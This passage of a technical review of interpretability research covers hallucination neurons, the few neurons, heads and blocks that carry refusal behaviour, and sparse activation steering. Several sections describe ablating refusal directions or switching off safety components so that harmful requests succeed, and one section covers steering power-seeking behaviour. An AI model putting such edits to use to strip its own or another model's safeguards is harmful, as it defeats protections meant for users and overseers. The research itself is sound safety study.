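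| Model | Share of neurons | Trivia: H-neurons | Trivia: random | Invented: H-neurons | Invented: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.001% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
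| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.002% is about nine neurons. The H-neurons predicted hallucination better than random neurons in every comparison except one. They did worse on invented questions in Llama 3.1 8B, although Gao and colleagues say they were better across all models and settings. Random neurons also scored above 60% on trivia in five of the six models, so many neurons carry some information about hallucination.

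To test whether the H-neurons cause behaviour as well as predict it, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply. The effect was fairly small, at about 3 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, and it didn't always rise steadily.

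In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They used stricter labels, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. In Gemma 3 4B, the search selected nine of 348,160 neurons on general trivia, eight on biomedical questions and four on questions from the web. The classifiers still detected false answers very well on the biomedical questions, but only slightly better than chance on the web questions.

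Switching the neurons off produced much less impressive results. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues treat them as support for a causal role. But removing a cause of false answers might be expected to raise accuracy, not lower it. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so accuracy may have fallen because the models became less compliant and refused more often.

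The comparison with random neurons is also hard to interpret. Cavus and colleagues list values of 0.482 and 0.504 for random neurons from the same layers. If these are accuracies, switching off random neurons changed the scores by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points, which is not clearly less than the effect of switching off the selected neurons.

Other tests by Cavus and colleagues suggest that the selected neurons have many substitutes. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier did not use. When they resampled the training data and repeated the search, the new selections overlapped only moderately.

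The L1 penalty helps to explain this. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and a good prediction needs a total weight of 2. The L1 penalty is the same whether the classifier puts all the weight on one neuron or splits it evenly, and a little noise in the data is enough to make it choose just one. The L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, would be 4 for either neuron alone but only 2 for an even split, so it spreads the weight. When Cavus and colleagues used L2, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the highest ranked. The small number of H-neurons is therefore partly a result of the L1 penalty.

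The different sets of questions may still share a small core of neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the selections for trivia and biomedical questions had four neurons in common, far more than expected by chance, and neuron 4146 in layer 16 was important across both datasets and both models. But no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, so nine neurons can be enough to detect false answers to trivia without being where the model produces hallucinations in general.

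## How few parts of a model carry its safety behaviour?

Reported estimates of how much of a model carries its safety behaviour range from 0.3% of its neurons to almost half of the attention and MLP blocks in its earlier layers. The estimates differ partly because some count neurons and others count blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons, and partly because some researchers restored safe behaviour while others removed it. It is also unclear what these parts do, because recognising a harmful request, deciding to refuse it and wording the refusal may depend on different parts of the model.

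### Neurons that change during safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activity changes when a model learns to answer safely. They taught Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then gave each model safety training on pairs of answers, one more harmful than the other. The training only multiplied activations in the MLP blocks by learned factors. The original weights stayed unchanged, so the researchers could compare each neuron before and after.

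They let the instruction-trained model answer 200 prompts, then ran both versions of the model on the resulting text. Each neuron received a change score:

change score = √(average over the answer's tokens of (activation before − activation after)²)

Suppose safety training raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 0.6 on one token and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 on another. The average activation rises by only 0.05, but the change score is √((0.4² + 0.3²)/2), or about 0.35, because squaring stops the rise and the fall from cancelling out.

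A neuron can change without affecting the answer, so they tested causation by copying activations from one model into the other:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and record the chosen neurons' activations.
2. Run the model without safety training on the same text, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
3. Add the token that this patched model predicts, and repeat until the answer is complete.

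Chen and colleagues report that copying the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores restored more than 90% of the safety performance. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. They measured safety performance with a separate model that scores how harmful an answer is, with lower scores for safer answers.

The 90% figure depends on how it is calculated. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −13.6 after it and −12.6 with the copied activations patched in. The patched score is 93% of the safety-trained score, but patching closed only 81% of the gap between the two models. The next table shows the share of the gap closed on four sets of harmful prompts, calculated from the published scores. Chen and colleagues did not use any of these sets to choose the neurons.

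| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The neurons transfer well to new prompts, though not perfectly. They also improved the safety of models that had no instruction training, closing 63% to 67% of the gap on BeaverTails. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by at most 0.5.

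As a baseline, Chen and colleagues copied 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, and found no effect. But most neurons barely changed during safety training. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 had a change score above 0.1. Copying a random neuron therefore usually leaves its activation almost unchanged, so this baseline matches the number of neurons but not the size of the edit.

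The copied activations also depend on the rest of the safety-trained model. In Llama 2 and Mistral, most of the selected neurons are in late layers, where their values depend on what earlier layers have computed. The experiment therefore shows that about 5% of the neurons can pass on most of the effect of safety training, but not that they could produce that effect without the other 95%.

### Safety and helpfulness use the same neurons

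Safety training often makes a model less helpful, an effect called the alignment tax. To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues trained further copies of each model on other kinds of preference, including helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text. In Llama 2, the neurons that changed most for safety were largely those that changed most for helpfulness, but they overlapped much less with those that changed most for reasoning or information extraction.

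About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety list and the helpfulness list. If each list had 20,000 of Llama 2's neurons, about 1,100 would be on both by chance. Chen and colleagues then copied the shared neurons' activations between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness.

| Model | Helpful activations in the safe model: harm | Helpfulness | Safe activations in the helpful model: harm | Helpfulness |
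|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

The same neurons made a model more helpful but more harmful with one set of activations, and safer but less helpful with the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because helpfulness and safety need different activation patterns in shared neurons.

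Both scores came from BeaverTails questions, which makes the result less surprising. A full answer to a harmful question probably counts as both helpful and harmful, while a refusal counts as neither, so any neurons that switch the model between answering and refusing would change both scores together. Measuring helpfulness on harmless questions would show whether the conflict extends to ordinary use.

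### Whole attention and MLP blocks

Siu and colleagues counted whole blocks instead of neurons. For each of four models, they found the layer where ablating the refusal direction worked best. They then asked which earlier attention and MLP blocks they had to edit, by removing the refusal direction from each block's output, to get about the same effect.

Their procedure starts by editing every earlier block, then drops blocks from the edit one at a time, first those that matter least for removing the refusal direction, then those that matter least for the attack success rate. It stops when dropping any remaining block would lower that rate by more than 5 percentage points.

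| Model | Components kept | Share of upstream components | Steering effect kept | Success rate with only the left-out components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The totals include only the components before the chosen layer, counting the step that turns tokens into the first residual stream, so the selected sets would be a smaller share of the whole model.

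These sets are sufficient for the edit to work, but smaller sets might be too. Suppose editing block A alone stops refusals, and so does editing B and C together. Starting with all three edited, the procedure can drop any one of them. If it drops A first, it has to keep both B and C, even though A alone would have been enough.

Real models have a lot of this redundancy. At the start of the second stage, leaving out any single block made almost no difference in any of the four models. At 55% to 73% of the steps, two or more blocks were nearly tied as the next to remove. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, they got somewhat different sets with similar success rates. In Phi-4 Mini, eight components appeared in every set and nine others in only some. Making the stopping rule stricter or looser gave sets containing 20% to 56% of the upstream components.

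Redundancy may also explain the last column of the table. In Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, editing only the left-out components did almost nothing, which is good evidence that the selected ones matter most. Editing the left-out components had a noticeable effect only in Mistral and Qwen, the two models with the smallest selected sets. If several blocks have the same function, the procedure can discard many of them, so a small share may indicate redundancy rather than concentration.

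### Attention heads

Most of the recent work on safety and attention studies individual heads. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, gave each head and neuron an on-off switch and used gradient descent on 100 examples to decide which to turn off. The search rewarded them for ending refusals while switching off as little as possible. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.8% of harmful requests succeeded before the edit:

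| What the search could switch off | Heads switched off | Neurons switched off | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% |
| Heads only | 8.89% | none | 60.2% |
| Neurons only | none | 0.32% | 96.1% |

The 3.03% is 31 of the model's 1,024 heads. It isn't the minimum needed, because the search that could switch off only neurons did almost as well without switching off any heads. The neuron percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues use a broader definition that can count any output of a weight matrix as a neuron. The edits also did some general damage, lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 5.5 to 10.4 percentage points across the three versions.

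Yu and colleagues also looked for a small circuit that could refuse by itself. When they kept only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, the attack success rate was zero, and they conclude that the circuit is sufficient for safety. But a model that has lost about 99% of its heads and neurons may be unable to write a coherent answer, which would also give a rate of zero. Elsewhere in the paper, they themselves dismiss a low attack success rate because the model had collapsed. A convincing test would have to check that the reduced model still writes refusals to harmful requests and doesn't refuse harmless ones.

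*First Token Matters* (2026) selected far more heads: the 200 highest-ranked in Llama 3.1 8B, about a fifth of the total, and 200 in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers chose that number, so it doesn't measure how many heads refusal needs. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that removing up to 20 top-ranked safety heads barely changed refusals in three models. Either other heads can take over when those are removed, or the ranking doesn't reliably identify the heads that refusal depends on.

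### The weights that safety training adds

Attention heads seem less important in experiments that move weights from one model to another. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two pairs of models with the same architecture, where only one model in each pair had safety training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model, then counted how often it refused prompts that it had previously answered and the safety-trained model had refused.

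In a pair of 7-billion-weight models based on Qwen, copying all the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. The other pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern in smaller tests. MLP blocks hold about four times as many weights as attention blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison isn't quite even.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into groups of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 were the best single group in all six combinations of model pair and test set. In one of the six, however, no group produced any refusals, so the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. Even in the Qwen-based pair, layers 8 to 11 caused only 13 refusals out of 100.

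The effect of copying one group also depends on which others are copied with it. On one set of 30 prompts, the eight groups in the Llama-based pair caused three refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. In the larger test of the Qwen-based pair, six groups caused 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. Assigning each group a fixed share of the model's safety therefore makes little sense.

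Other methods have located safety-related activity at different depths. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that signals for harmful and harmless prompts were strongest in late layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, across eight languages. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), the attention heads with the most influence on refusal were mostly in the lower layers. These results may be compatible, because the layers where a signal is strongest can differ from those whose weights changed during safety training.

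### Do different prompts pick out the same parts?

If a model has a distinct set of safety parts, different collections of harmful prompts should lead to roughly the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four published methods, which look for single weights, neurons, layers, or weights added by LoRA fine-tuning. They applied the methods for weights and neurons to ten collections of prompts and measured the agreement as

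overlap = (number of parts in all ten sets) / (number of parts in at least one set)

The overlap was 0.28 to 0.72 for single weights, depending on the model and scoring rule, 0.48 to 0.62 for neurons, and 0.01 to 0.45 for LoRA weights. The method for layers rests on the claim that safety depends on consecutive middle layers, but Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce its final step or get the same layers from three different collections.

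They describe the agreement as low to moderate and doubt that current methods can find a stable safety region. But the measure is strict. Suppose each set has 100 parts, of which 80 are in all ten sets and 20 are in no other set. The overlap is then 80/(80 + 200), or 0.29, even though any two sets share 80% of their parts. So an overlap of 0.29 is compatible with a large common core, but doesn't prove there is one.

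When Li and colleagues excluded neurons that were also important for harmless prompts, the overlap for neurons fell to between 0.14 and 0.19. Much of the original overlap must have come from neurons that the model also uses for ordinary requests. This second result is harder to reconcile with a separate safety region, and it fits the finding that safety and helpfulness share neurons.

Chen and colleagues reported much better agreement, with an overlap above 95% between safety neurons from five training runs. But those runs differed only in their random seeds, so the overlap shows that training changes the same neurons each time. It doesn't show that every collection of harmful prompts would lead to the same neurons.

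### Recognising harm, refusing and wording the refusal

A model could detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) therefore distinguishes attention heads that help detect harmful requests from those that help produce a refusal. An attack success rate doesn't show which kind failed, because it rises in either case.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, divide the process into stages, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". They identify three groups of parts:

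- **Detection heads** pay more attention to the harmful word than to the harmless one in its place. Most are in early and middle layers.
- **Safety neurons** add vectors that point along the refusal direction while the model writes a refusal.
- **Refusal heads** do the same through attention.

Switching off detection heads or safety neurons weakened the refusal heads' contribution, and switching off the neurons weakened it more. Chu and colleagues also strengthened all three groups at once in six models. Under an attack that adds misleading text to harmful requests, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.2% to 69.7%.

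The components' labels are less certain than their effects. A head might attend to "bomb" because it is a more striking word than "model", even if the head doesn't detect harm. The two papers also define "safety neuron" differently. Chen and colleagues chose neurons by how much they changed in training, while Chu and colleagues chose them by what they add to the residual stream, so the two groups could be quite different.

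Siu and colleagues found a similar split between attention and MLP blocks. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. MLP blocks mostly pushed towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. This suggests that MLP blocks supply a fairly constant tendency to refuse, and attention adjusts that tendency according to the request.

This seems to contradict Zong and colleagues, who found that MLP weights mattered far more than attention weights. But they measured what safety training had added to a model that could already follow a conversation. If that model's attention heads could already detect harmful words, training might mainly have changed how the MLP blocks responded. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

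*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a small fraction of attention heads suppresses refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A model's safety behaviour therefore depends on the balance between the parts that promote refusal and the parts that suppress it, and counting only those that promote it would miss some that matter.

The wording of a refusal may involve other parts of the model. Chen and colleagues checked which tokens the top safety neurons in Llama 2 make more likely, and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. Those neurons apparently don't work by directly promoting words such as "sorry".

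In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report that single neurons can gate refusal in seven models. Many other parts of a model can still contribute to a decision that a single neuron gates.

A part that makes a model refuse more often doesn't necessarily help it recognise harm. Zong and colleagues also tested 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained Qwen-based model wrongly refused and its partner answered. The MLP weights that made the partner refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts also made it refuse 33 of these harmless ones. Copying only layers 8 to 11 made it refuse just one harmless prompt, but only 13 harmful ones.

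## Does changing fewer components give more precise control?

Changing fewer components sometimes gives more precise control, but the gains seem to come mainly from choosing the right ones. Control is precise if an edit has its intended effect and changes little else. Researchers hope that most coordinates of a steering vector do nothing for the behaviour, or even work against it. If so, leaving those coordinates unchanged should preserve the effect and reduce side effects.

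A small example shows when this would work. Suppose the steering vector is (2, 2, 2). Raising the first, second or third coordinate by one unit strengthens the intended behaviour by 2, 0 or 1 respectively, and impairs some unrelated ability by 0, 2 or 1. The full vector has an intended effect of 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 and a side effect of 0 + 4 + 2 = 6.

- Dropping the second coordinate keeps the intended effect at 6 and cuts the side effect to 2.
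- Dropping the first cuts the intended effect to 2 and leaves the side effect at 6.
- Keeping all three but shrinking the vector to a third of its length cuts both effects to 2.

A badly pruned vector can therefore be worse than a weaker dense one. Side effects can also cancel out. If the third coordinate improved the unrelated ability by 2 instead of impairing it by 1, the full vector would have no side effect, and dropping the third coordinate would create a side effect of 4.

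Small edits to real models can do damage. Changing the nine coordinates that switched off refusal in Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity on ordinary text more than using the full vector did. Training only the supposed super weights of OLMo-1B ruined its answers.

### Steering at most 100 activations

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that steering a whole block changes harmful numbers along with helpful ones. The chat version of LLaMA2-7B answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering all 128 outputs of one attention head in layer 27 with SADI, an existing method, raised this to 73.7%. The researchers then steered one in every four of those outputs, each by itself. Some raised accuracy and others lowered it, and the best, number 84, brought it to 74.5%.

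The best of 32 candidates had an advantage of 0.8 points on 3,270 questions, which could easily be luck. In Feng and colleagues' example, output 84 also works by making "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If the model answers "no" too often, any push towards "yes" will raise its accuracy without helping it understand the questions.

Their full method, AUSteer, searches the whole model:

1. Take up to 1,000 questions and run the model on each one twice, once with a right answer attached and once with a wrong one.
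2. For each activation, find the share of questions on which it is higher with the right answer (r₊) and the share on which it is lower (r₋). The larger share is the activation's score.
3. Rank the activations from all layers together and keep the top k, where k is at most 100.
4. On new questions, replace each chosen activation x with x + αr₊x if it is usually higher with right answers, or with x − αr₋x if it is usually lower.

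One version of AUSteer chooses among the outputs of attention heads, and the other chooses among the coordinates that MLP blocks write to the residual stream. AUSteer scores an activation by the share of questions on which it is higher, regardless of the size of the difference. An activation that is higher by 0.01 on 950 of 1,000 questions scores 0.95, while one that is higher by 5 on 600 questions scores 0.6. This lets AUSteer compare layers fairly, because activations tend to grow with depth and ranking them by size would favour late layers.

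AUSteer makes large changes to the few activations it steers. The best values of α were between 8 and 100, and the score is at least 0.5 unless some pairs are tied, so an activation of the first kind becomes at least 5 times as large at α = 8 and at least 51 times as large at α = 100. An activation of the second kind changes sign. The rule also ignores whether an activation is positive. If an activation is −1 with right answers and −2 with wrong ones, it counts as higher with right answers, but multiplying −1 by ten gives −10, which is closer to the value for wrong answers.

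The next table shows average accuracy on five sets of common-sense and arithmetic questions.

| Model | No steering | SADI (whole heads) | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 56.0% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

SADI, the strongest existing method on average, changed between 2 and 64 whole heads. AUSteer did better while changing at most 100 activations, although one of its two versions barely beat SADI in LLaMA2-7B.

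Feng and colleagues also replaced parts of the MLP version in Gemma 2 9B to find out where the gain came from:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.96% |
| Activations chosen by the difference between right and wrong answers | 83.12% |
| Same strength for every chosen activation | 83.04% |
| A fixed amount added to each activation, instead of multiplying it | 82.05% |
| Activations chosen at random | 79.08% |
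| No steering | 78.21% |

Choosing the activations well raised the score by almost 5 points, and multiplying them instead of adding a fixed amount raised it by about 2. When the sparse method added a fixed amount, it scored exactly the same as SADI, so its advantage over SADI depends on how it changes the activations as well as how few it changes.

Another test seems to support sparsity more directly. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, LLaMA2-7B scored 70.8% without steering and 82.8% with fewer than 100 steered activations. The score fell to 77.2% with 200 activations and 73.2% with 500, and returned to 70.8% with 1,000. But all of these versions multiply activations. With an ordinary steering vector, which adds a fixed amount to all 4,096 coordinates at one layer, the model scored 75.2%. So steering thousands of numbers can help, but apparently only if the method adds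 to them instead of multiplying them.

Tuning may explain some of the gain. Feng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 for both k and α on each task, and they don't report using separate validation questions for this main search. A quicker search on 100 examples still gave LLaMA2-7B an average of 61.0%, so tuning on the test questions probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

The AUSteer paper didn't test whether steering for one task harms performance on another. In its closest test, three people rated the quality of open-ended answers on a five-point scale. AUSteer's ratings were within 0.2 points of those for the block-level methods, which suggests that it harms fluency no more than they do but gives little evidence about other abilities.

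### Learning which coordinates to change

Instead of ranking coordinates and discarding the lowest, a researcher can train the choice of coordinates together with the steering vector. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, do this with a method called CAS-BiPO. The edit is

h ← h + α(m ⊙ v)

where v is the direction and m is a mask with one entry per coordinate. During training, each entry of m can take any value from 0 to 1. Afterwards, entries above a threshold become 1 and the rest become 0.

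The training data are questions with two answers, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. At each step, the program picks s = +1 or s = −1 at random, applies the edit with that sign, and lowers

−log σ(sβ(Δ₊ − Δ₋)) + sλ(|m₁| + |m₂| + … + |m_d|)

Here Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the amounts by which the edit raises the log-probability of the desired and the undesired answer, and β is a constant. The first term trains the vector to favour the desired answer when added and the undesired answer when subtracted. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes entries of the mask towards zero. Its strength, λ, rises when the mask uses more coordinates than the target and falls when it uses fewer.

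As written, however, the penalty also contains s, so it shrinks the mask when s = +1 and enlarges it when s = −1. Since both signs are equally likely, the two effects roughly cancel. This may be why the target made so little difference. For power-seeking, Doan and colleagues set targets of 30%, 20% and 10% of the coordinates, but the trained masks used 32% to 34% in all three cases.

The paper's headline figure of 10–30% of coordinates is therefore the target, and the actual shares were mostly higher. The table compares CAS-BiPO with the method it extends, BiPO, which trains a vector without a mask. A judge model scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more of the behaviour. The last row gives attack success rates, where lower is better.

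| Behaviour | BiPO | CAS-BiPO | Coordinates that CAS-BiPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 | 29–34% |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 | 29–34% |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 | 43–45% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0% | 1.7–2.3% | 43–45% |

Doan and colleagues conclude that the sparse vectors keep 97–100% of the dense vectors' effect, but they calculate this by dividing the sparse vectors' scores by the dense vectors' scores. A model with no power-seeking would still score 1, and the unsteered model probably scores about 2, because the dense vector gave 1.79 at a strength of −1 and 2.16 at +1. Measured from a baseline of 2, the sparse vectors lost roughly 6% to 10% of the effect on power-seeking.

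The sparse vectors did better than the dense vector at suppressing behaviours, which is the more likely use. At a strength of −2, they reduced the power-seeking score to between 1.51 and 1.56, while the dense vector reduced it to 1.75. For wealth-seeking, the sparse vectors scored 1.12 to 1.14 and the dense vector scored 1.40. The comparison also depends on the strength. In the test of steering against jailbreaks, 49% of attacks succeeded with the sparse vectors and 82% with the dense one at a strength of 1, but the dense vector was slightly better at a strength of 2.

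Differences in training could account for such gains. Doan and colleagues also compared the adjustable penalty with a fixed one on power-seeking. Both left about a third of the coordinates in use, but the fixed penalty produced a worse result than the dense vector, while the adjustable penalty produced a better one. On the paper's preference score, where higher is better, the fixed penalty got 0.768, the dense vector 0.824 and the adjustable penalty 0.885 to 0.891.

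Doan and colleagues report that one mask with 26.7% of the coordinates captured 94.3% of the activation changes at the next layer, which they present as evidence that the mask finds the coordinates that matter. That result is almost guaranteed because the residual stream carries any edit forward, so the edited coordinates will show most of the change one layer later whether or not they influence the answer. They also didn't test whether the sparse vectors do less damage to unrelated abilities, though they list such checks among the requirements for practical use.

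### How much do sparse edits harm other abilities?

Siu and colleagues measured the side effects of two edits. The full edit removed the refusal direction from the output of every attention and MLP block before a chosen layer. The sparse edit changed only the blocks they had selected, and only about half of the coordinates. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, arithmetic with the GSM8K word problems, and prediction with perplexity on a large collection of text. Each cell shows the change from the unedited model, first for the full edit and then for the sparse one.

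| Model | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | −22.4 / −2.0 | −28.1 / −1.4 | +2.59 / +0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.5 / −0.6 | −1.6 / −3.0 | +0.27 / +0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.7 / −0.3 | +0.1 / +0.4 | +0.02 / −0.02 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.2 / −1.0 | −0.8 / −1.0 | +0.03 / +0.02 |

In Phi-4 Mini, the full edit lowered the MMLU score by 22.4 points, while the sparse edit lowered it by only 2.0 and kept about 93% of the effect on refusal. This is the best evidence that a sparse edit can be more precise. In the other three models, the full edit did little harm, so a sparse edit had little to improve. The sparse edit was slightly worse on GSM8K in Gemma and Mistral. The gap in Gemma, about 18 questions out of 1,319, is small enough to be chance.

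The two edits differ in both the blocks and the coordinates they change, and Siu and colleagues didn't test these differences separately. The coordinates probably matter less, because the ones they kept account for 95% of the refusal direction's squared length. The edit to each selected block is therefore almost the same as it would be with all the coordinates. By contrast, the sparse edit to Phi-4 Mini skips 17 of the model's 28 blocks.

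Those 17 include every block in the first four layers. Early blocks often produce values that the rest of a model depends on, such as massive activations, so the sparse edit may do less harm because it avoids particular blocks. Editing 11 random blocks, or all the blocks from the fifth layer onwards, would help to separate the effect of how many blocks are edited from the effect of which ones. It would also help to measure the damage from the simplest dense edit, which removes the refusal direction once, from the residual stream at the chosen layer. Siu and colleagues used that edit as their benchmark for refusal, but did not include it in their tests of other abilities.

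### Single neurons and autoencoder features

Steering with one neuron usually changes every coordinate of the residual stream, because the experimenter adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the stream. Whether the edit counts as sparse therefore depends on whether we count neurons or coordinates.

Shone and Dunlap found that such vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the tokens that each neuron's output makes more likely. This required no training on labelled examples, so the advantage over the trained methods was convenience. Their finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once also gives some reason to expect fewer side effects from a well-chosen neuron.

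Pushing a single neuron can be a large intervention. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3 8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. Another 4% or so of the replies were off topic. The added vectors were between half and one and a quarter times as long as a typical residual stream at that layer, so these were very large edits. An AI model labelled the replies and nobody has checked its labels, so the percentages are approximate.

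Steering with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has often worked less well than prompting or fine-tuning, which may be partly due to a poor choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that detect a pattern in the input from features that change the output. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, few features did both. Features chosen for their effect on the output steered better and left the text more coherent.

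Features with similar descriptions can behave differently. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe ten groups of three to five such features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. For example, three features appeared to represent blue, but only one steered the model's answer to "What is the color of a sapphire?" These groups show that a label alone is not enough to choose a feature. The researchers picked them to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

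Keeping only the features that look relevant can also discard part of what makes a vector work. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* used an SAE to rewrite a steering vector as a sum of features. Removing the irrelevant features gave a better vector, but keeping only the obviously relevant ones gave a notably worse one. The most successful version was only moderately sparse.

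### Small parts of a vector can do the most harm

Pruning by size assumes that the small parts of a steering vector hardly matter. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found parts that are small but very influential. They measured how well a vector works by the loss

L = −log(probability of a target token)

where the target is a first word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. If the vector changes by a small amount u along some direction, the loss changes by about

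gu + ½λu²

Here g is the slope of the loss along that direction and λ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Azizi and colleagues call directions with very large curvature, positive or negative, "sharp". In one case, the curvature along the sharpest direction was 3,727 times that along the flattest one.

With differences like that, a small share of a vector's squared length can account for most of the curved part of its effect. Suppose a sharp direction holds 1% of the squared length and has 400 times the curvature of the rest. The contributions of the sharp direction and the remaining 99% are then proportional to 0.01 × 400 = 4 and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, respectively.

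Azizi and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four behaviours, at three layers each, which gives 36 conditions. In each condition, they found the 15 sharpest directions and steered with only the part of the difference-in-means vector that lay along them. That part held 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering with it made the model favour the opposite of the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. The rate was 100% at all three layers when they tried to strengthen refusals in Llama 3.1 8B.

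The sharp directions may not be the only problem, because for three of the four behaviours the complete vector also pointed the wrong way at most layers. Stronger evidence that the sharp part is harmful comes from removing it. The cleaned vector had a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original, yet it gave better results in all 25 conditions where the models wrote longer answers.

The cleaned vector isn't sparse. Subtracting 15 directions from a vector generally changes every coordinate slightly and sets none to zero. Azizi and colleagues therefore made steering more reliable without using fewer coordinates.

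Their result doesn't conflict with the success of the gradient rule, which kept the coordinates to which a model was most sensitive, because that rule averages the slope over many prompts. If a coordinate has a slope of +5 on half of the prompts and −5 on the other half, the average is zero and the rule discards it. The main part of the curvature depends on squared sensitivities, which don't cancel, so a direction with such erratic effects can still be sharp. To be good for steering, a coordinate needs a large effect that is consistent across prompts.

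In Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours, the separation between the two sets of examples, which determines the size of a difference-in-means vector, did not predict how well steering worked. This is another reason not to choose components by size. Siu and colleagues pruned refusal vectors by size and preserved their effect, but they kept almost all of each vector's squared length.

### Sparsity or better selection?

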